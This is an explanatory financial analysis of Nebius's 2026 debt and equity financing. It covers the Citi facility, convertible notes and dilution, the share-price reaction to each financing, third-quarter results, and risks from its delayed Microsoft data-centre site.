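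The parent is a borrower alongside two subsidiaries, and Citi's collateral is substantially all of their assets, with some exceptions. Citi therefore has a claim on far more of Nebius's assets than the July lenders do. Nebius must also keep a minimum amount of cash or similar assets available, but it has not disclosed that minimum. It also has not disclosed how much of the facility it has drawn, so adding the full $3.5 billion to its debt could overstate what it owes.

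Nebius probably did not need the Citi facility to finish 2026. It began the year with $3.7 billion in cash and had raised about $15.7 billion, before fees, by the end of August from NVIDIA, share sales, notes and the July loan. The total is about $2.4 billion more than the $17 billion gap left by prepayments, but that surplus would not last long at the current rate of spending. Nebius said the facility gave it flexibility over when to arrange longer-term financing for 2027 and beyond. It had reason to wait, because a fall in CoreWeave's bonds had set off a sell-off in AI infrastructure shares the week before the announcement, according to Collins (2026), in *Nebius gets $3.5 billion Citi facility for data center growth*.

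### Who gains and loses from secured debt

Secured debt does not dilute shareholders, because the lender receives interest and repayment but no right to shares. Morningstar's *Nebius Shares Down on $3.5 Billion Loan for Data Centers, GPUs* (2026) gives a share price of $158.89 on the day of the announcement. At that price, Nebius would have had to sell about 22 million shares to raise $3.5 billion. But a bridge loan may only postpone the dilution, since Nebius named equity as one of the sources it might use next.

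The convertible noteholders carry more of the risk because their notes are unsecured claims on the parent company. The July lenders have first claim on the GPUs and the contract in the two borrowing subsidiaries, so noteholders can expect only what remains in those subsidiaries after the loan is repaid. The Citi facility affects noteholders more because its collateral includes the parent's own assets.

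Suppose Nebius failed with $10 billion of assets, $13.5 billion of notes outstanding and the Citi facility fully drawn, ignoring accretion and all other creditors. If the facility were unsecured, Citi and the noteholders would each recover 59 cents on the dollar. Because it is secured, Citi would instead be repaid in full if its collateral covered all the assets, leaving noteholders with 48 cents. The loan also brings in cash, so noteholders lose out only if Nebius spends it on assets that turn out to be worth less than the loan.

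Nebius is likely to need much more secured borrowing in 2027, when it plans to spend $40 billion to $45 billion and expects $17 billion to $20 billion in prepayments. It estimates that prepayments and borrowing against contracts will cover 75% to 85% of the spending, a share that also includes its own cash, according to ServerNews. The company's chief revenue officer, Marc Boroditsky, said only that there "may be some degree of asset-based financing", although Prior wrote that Nebius had already secured these funds.

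At the middle of each range, Nebius would need about $15.5 billion from secured borrowing and existing cash, 20 times the size of July's loan. Another $8.5 billion has no assigned source, and Boroditsky said Nebius might raise it from debt or equity investors if market conditions improved. By October 2027, Nebius must also repay whatever it has drawn from Citi.

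## Dilution and the response of investors and analysts

Between December 2024 and August 2026, Nebius issued or took payment for about 95 million shares. Holders of its convertible notes could turn them into another 69 million, but at the share price of early December 2026, most would be better off waiting for cash repayment.

### The share count

In its second-quarter results, Nebius (2026) reported 271,855,218 shares outstanding at the end of June. In August, an exchange of old notes for shares added about 15.8 million, bringing the total to roughly 287.7 million. The percentages below use that estimate.

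| Financing | Status of the shares | Shares | Percentage of shares outstanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 placement | Issued | 33.3 million | 11.6% |
| September 2025 share sale | Issued | 12.4 million | 4.3% |
| At-the-market sales, second quarter of 2026 | Issued | 12.7 million | 4.4% |
| August 2026 exchange | Issued | 15.8 million | 5.5% |
| NVIDIA's warrant | Paid for | 21.1 million | 7.3% |
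| Total issued or paid for | | 95.3 million | 33.1% |
| June 2025 notes not exchanged | Depend on conversion | 3.9 million | 1.4% |
| September 2025 notes | Depend on conversion | 22.8 million | 7.9% |
| March 2026 notes | Depend on conversion | 23.8 million | 8.3% |
| August 2026 notes | Depend on conversion | 18.1 million | 6.3% |
| Total dependent on conversion | | 68.6 million | 23.8% |

Each conversion figure is the issue's original principal multiplied by its conversion rate. For example, the August notes due 2030 consist of 3.45 million notes of $1,000, each convertible into 3.1902 shares, for a total of 11.0 million shares.

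A holder of 1 million shares owned 0.495% of Nebius before the December 2024 placement and owns about 0.348% now. That stake will shrink to 0.324% when NVIDIA takes its shares, and to 0.265% if every note converts. Even so, the value of the 1 million shares rose from about $22 million in November 2024 to about $113 million on December 3, 2026.

Nebius's share count rose by 69.7 million between just before the placement and June 2026, and share sales account for only 58.5 million of that. Awards to employees probably make up much of the rest. The 12.3 million shares left in the at-the-market programme could raise the count further.

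### The August 2026 exchange

When Nebius set the terms of the August 2026 notes, it also agreed to exchange $800 million of the June 2025 notes, half from each series, for about 15.8 million shares. It negotiated the exchanges separately with a small number of holders, according to StorageNewsletter's *Nebius Group Announces Pricing of Upsized Private Offering of $5.0 Billion* (2026). The shares were worth about $3.5 billion at the August 19 closing price of $223.90.

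Under the original terms, the same notes would have converted into 15.55 million shares, so the holders received about 250,000 extra shares, worth roughly $56 million. Nebius recorded a one-off cost of $49.5 million for inducing noteholders to convert, according to 金融界's *股价跳水！Nebius(NBIS.US)全年营收指引不及预期、明年资本开支指引超400亿美元，难缓AI支出融资担忧* (2026), a Chinese report on the third-quarter results.

The noteholders gained most. They had lent $800 million 14 months earlier and now held shares worth more than four times that amount. Almost all of the gain came from the rise in the share price, and they would have had it without the exchange. The extra shares compensated them for giving up future interest and the right to repayment if the share price collapsed.

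Nebius no longer has to pay $20 million a year in interest on these notes, or $980 million of accreted principal at maturity. It would probably not have had to repay the principal anyway, since holders would have converted at any share price above $64.31. From December 10, 2026, Nebius could also have pushed holders of the notes due 2029 to convert by announcing an early redemption, without offering extra shares, and it could have done the same with the other series six months later. In early December, the share price was still high enough to do this. In hindsight, Nebius paid about $50 million mainly to remove old debt while taking on $5.75 billion of new debt.

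### Conversion or repayment

Each remaining note will either become new shares or be repaid in cash, so adding the 68.6 million shares to the full debt would count the same notes twice. The next table assumes that the share price is the same at every maturity and that Nebius settles all conversions in shares.

| Share price at maturity | New shares | Accreted principal to repay |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | None | $15.8 billion |
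| $113 | 3.9 million | $15.5 billion |
| $170 | 26.7 million | $11.9 billion |
| $250 | 50.5 million | $6.7 billion |
| $350 | 61.5 million | $2.9 billion |
| $450 | 68.6 million | None |

Nebius shares were at about $113 on December 3, below the lowest conversion price, $138.75, of the September 2025, March 2026 and August 2026 notes. If no holders convert these notes, Nebius must repay about $15.5 billion over five years.

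| Year | Notes falling due | Accreted principal |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | September 2025 notes ($1,818 million), August 2026 notes ($3,795 million) | $5,613 million |
| 2031 | March 2026 notes | $3,105 million |
| 2032 | September 2025 notes | $1,818 million |
| 2033 | March 2026 notes | $2,100 million |
| 2034 | August 2026 notes | $2,875 million |
| Total | | $15,512 million |

The August notes mature on February 15, 2030 and February 15, 2034, half a year short of full four- and eight-year terms. If not converted, they would therefore cost about 3.2% and 7.1% a year, slightly more than the earlier estimates.

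Published debt totals can be confusing because some include accretion. EconoTimes' *Nebius Secures Citi Credit Access While Convertible Notes Preserve Dilution Risk* (2026) gives $10.04 billion of convertible principal at the end of June, when Nebius had borrowed $8.5 billion through its notes. The higher figure is close to what Nebius would owe on those notes at maturity.

A low share price would spare shareholders the dilution from conversion, but it could dilute them more if Nebius had to sell shares to repay the notes. Raising the $15.5 billion at $113 a share would require issuing 137 million shares, twice as many as if every note converted. Nebius will probably try to repay the notes from its cash flow or replace them with new debt.

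### The share price around each financing

Nebius often announced contracts or results around the same time as a financing, so it is hard to tell how investors judged the financing itself.

| Date | Financing | Share price | Other news |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2, 2024 | $700 million placement | Up 26% over December | Narrower revenue target |
| June 2, 2025 | June 2025 notes | $36.75 before the sale, $92.50 on September 10 | Microsoft contract on September 8 |
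| September 10, 2025 | Notes and share sale | $92.50 at the sale, around $84 at the end of the year | Microsoft contract two days earlier |
| November 11, 2025 | At-the-market programme announced | Down about 7% | Third-quarter results, first Meta contract |
| March 11, 2026 | NVIDIA's warrant announced | Up 16% | |
| March 17, 2026 | March 2026 notes | Down 10.5%, then a partial recovery | Second Meta contract that month |
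| July 17, 2026 | $775 million secured loan | Up more than 7% before the market opened on July 20 | Filing on NVIDIA's stake |
| August 19, 2026 | August 2026 notes | $223.90 that day, about $210 on August 24 | Second-quarter results on August 12 |
| October 22, 2026 | Citi facility announced | Down, to $158.89 | Sell-off in AI infrastructure shares |

The share price movements in the first three rows span months, so they are weak evidence of how investors responded to the financings. The 7% fall in November 2025 is only slightly better evidence, because Zacks' *Nebius' Q3 Loss Widens Y/Y, Revenues Rise on AI Demand, Stock Down* (2025) attributed it to larger losses and a tighter revenue outlook. The Moscow Times' *Nvidia Reveals 9.3% Stake in AI Cloud Firm Nebius, Sending Shares Higher* (2026) reported that the rise in July followed a filing that showed NVIDIA with a 9.3% stake in Nebius.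 Most of that stake was the warrant, which Nebius had announced four months earlier.

The March 2026 warrant gave NVIDIA 21.1 million shares at $94.94 each, while the convertible notes issued that month could add at most 23.8 million at more than $180. The warrant diluted existing shareholders much more per dollar raised, yet the share price rose on news of the warrant and fell on news of the notes. NVIDIA's backing reassured investors about the company's prospects, and probably about its supply of chips. The notes came with no such backing, and their buyers had a reason to sell shares.

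Many buyers of convertible notes are hedge funds that want to profit from the note without betting on the share price. They therefore sell the company's shares short, which means borrowing shares, selling them and later buying shares to return to the lender. If the price falls, the profit on the short sale offsets the loss on the note.

A fund with $1 million of the March notes due 2031 could convert them into 5,458 shares and might sell about half that number short as a hedge. If every holder of the March notes did the same, they would sell 11.9 million shares, mostly within a few days. That is almost 5% of the 253.9 million shares that Nebius (2026) reported outstanding at the end of the month. Such sales push the price down even if the sellers think well of the company. They largely stop once the hedges are in place, which would fit the partial recovery. NVIDIA had agreed not to sell for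 six months.

In August, Nebius warned that holders who took part in the exchange might sell their new shares or change their hedges, which could lower the share price. But a fund that had already sold shares short could use its new shares to repay the lender, so some of the 15.8 million were probably never sold on the market.

The shares fell for six trading days up to August 24, then rose 4% to $218.47 by midday on August 25. Moadel (2026), in *Nebius Rises 4% Despite Adding $5.75B in Convertible Debt*, attributed the fall to investors preparing for a large note sale. Profit-taking by some holders is another likely cause, because the fall began on August 17, two days before Nebius set the terms of the notes, and followed a steep rise. The shares had gained more than 20% on August 12 on second-quarter results, according to Singh's Reuters report, *Nebius powers past estimates as customers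 race to secure AI computing power*. SiliconANGLE (2026) put the gain at 34%.

Nebius's shares also began to fall in October before the financing. They traded at $235.60 on October 5, according to Earnings Feed, a site that tracks SEC filings. They had lost a third of that value by the day Nebius announced the Citi facility, which was a week after the sell-off in CoreWeave's bonds and the sector's shares.

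### The third-quarter 2026 results

Nebius's shares fell much further on November 12, when the company published its third-quarter results. Revenue of $980.8 million was 8% above analysts' expectations, but the shares were down about 10% before the market opened and 19% during the day (Fóri, 2026, *-19 Prozent*). *Bauverzug* (2026), a German market report from November 13, described another double-digit fall and linked it to data centres that lacked power connections.

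Investors reacted mainly to the outlook. Nebius now expected 2026 revenue at the low end of its $3.0 billion to $3.4 billion range, while analysts had expected about $3.37 billion. Nebius announced the larger spending plans for 2026 and 2027 the same day, a week after a broad fall in AI shares.

Third-quarter revenue was also weaker than it looked because it included a one-off payment of $325 million, according to *Federal Lawsuit Over Generators Puts Nebius Group's … Microsoft Deal At Risk* (Scott, 2026). Without that payment, revenue would have been about $656 million, only 13% more than in the second quarter. To reach even $3.0 billion for the year, Nebius needs about $1.04 billion in the fourth quarter, 58% more than that adjusted figure.

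Nebius earned $50.4 million from operations, but financing costs turned this into a net loss of $37.5 million from continuing operations. Interest expense was $112.5 million, and the note exchange cost another $49.5 million. Nebius made a net profit of $393.3 million for the first nine months, but that included a $780.6 million gain from revaluing its stakes in other companies.

### The cases for and against the shares

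Optimists expect revenue to catch up with the spending. Nebius forecasts revenue of $12 billion to $13 billion for 2027, about four times its 2026 revenue, and expects to break even before tax by the end of that year. SiliconANGLE partly attributed the calm reaction to higher spending plans in August to the short payback period, which Nebius put at 22 months. By November, the company's estimate for comparable contracts was 19 months. But Nebius calculates payback from revenue, as ServerNews noted, so the true period is longer once power, rent, staff and interest are included.

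Moadel saw the larger size of the August note sale as a sign of confidence in Nebius's expansion. The sale shows that Nebius could still borrow on a large scale. It is weaker evidence that investors expected the share price to rise, because a hedge fund that has sold the shares short can profit from a note without expecting that.

The first argument against the shares is Nebius's growing debt. Its non-current debt, the part due in more than a year, rose from $8.5 billion at the end of June to $14.0 billion at the end of September, when the company had $7.43 billion in cash. Customer prepayments reduce its need to borrow, but Nebius can keep them only if it delivers the promised capacity.

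At least one large investor reduced its holding before the worst of the fall. Situational Awareness LP, a hedge fund that invests in AI, reported holding 12.4 million Class A shares in May and 8.0 million on September 30, according to EconoTimes' *Situational Awareness' Nebius Beneficial Ownership Totals 8.01 Million Shares on Sept. 30* (2026). The fund gave no reason in its filings, and it may have been taking profits after the price doubled. It still held almost 3% of Nebius.

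The concern that Nebius relies on a few customers is harder to answer. Nebius had $37.5 billion of contracted future revenue at the end of June. Firm commitments from Microsoft and Meta were originally worth more than $32 billion, so these two customers probably accounted for most of the total. Nebius has since signed its first multi-year contracts with Databricks, Datadog, Palantir and Snowflake, and says new contracts since the start of July exceed $12 billion. But its contracted future revenue had grown only to $38.7 billion by the end of September, so most of the new contracts either came after that date or do not count towards the total. It is too early to say how far they reduce the reliance on Microsoft and Meta.

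### The delayed Microsoft site

Nebius leases the Vineland data centre, where it is to serve Microsoft, from DataOne, which builds the site and supplies its power. DataOne began to retire some of the temporary generators before their replacements were ready, and Nebius moved the remaining deliveries to the second quarter of 2027, according to Scott. Fuel cells with a capacity of 328 megawatts are to replace the generators, and some are already running.

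On December 2, Vineland residents sued Microsoft, Nebius and DataOne over noise, vibration and pollution from 62 gas generators. The suit may matter little in the long run, since DataOne already plans to replace the generators with fuel cells. It would matter more if a court ordered the generators shut down before the fuel cells were ready.

Nebius says the affected contracts remain in force, and its 2027 revenue forecast already allows for the delay. Microsoft has a reason to wait because it seems to be short of capacity. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, said delays at companies such as Nebius had kept Microsoft's spending on AI infrastructure below plan, according to ServerNews' *У неооблачных партнёров Microsoft возникли задержки со строительством ИИ ЦОД* (2026).

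*Nebius-Aktie knickt nach Kurssprung ein* (2026), a German article of December 4, reports that the broker Rosenblatt kept its Buy rating and considered the delay only a minor setback. But the article warns that shareholders still face the risk because of a passage in the Microsoft contract. The passage most likely concerns Microsoft's rights if Nebius delivers late. Scott writes that all the capacity must be running by the end of June 2027, so deliveries planned for the second quarter leave little or no room for another delay.

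If Microsoft could refuse capacity delivered late, and did so, Nebius would still have the GPUs. It might rent them to others, perhaps at a higher price, since its recent contracts pay more than earlier ones, but it would first need a site with enough power. It would also lose income from a customer with an excellent credit rating, just when it plans to borrow billions against such contracts.
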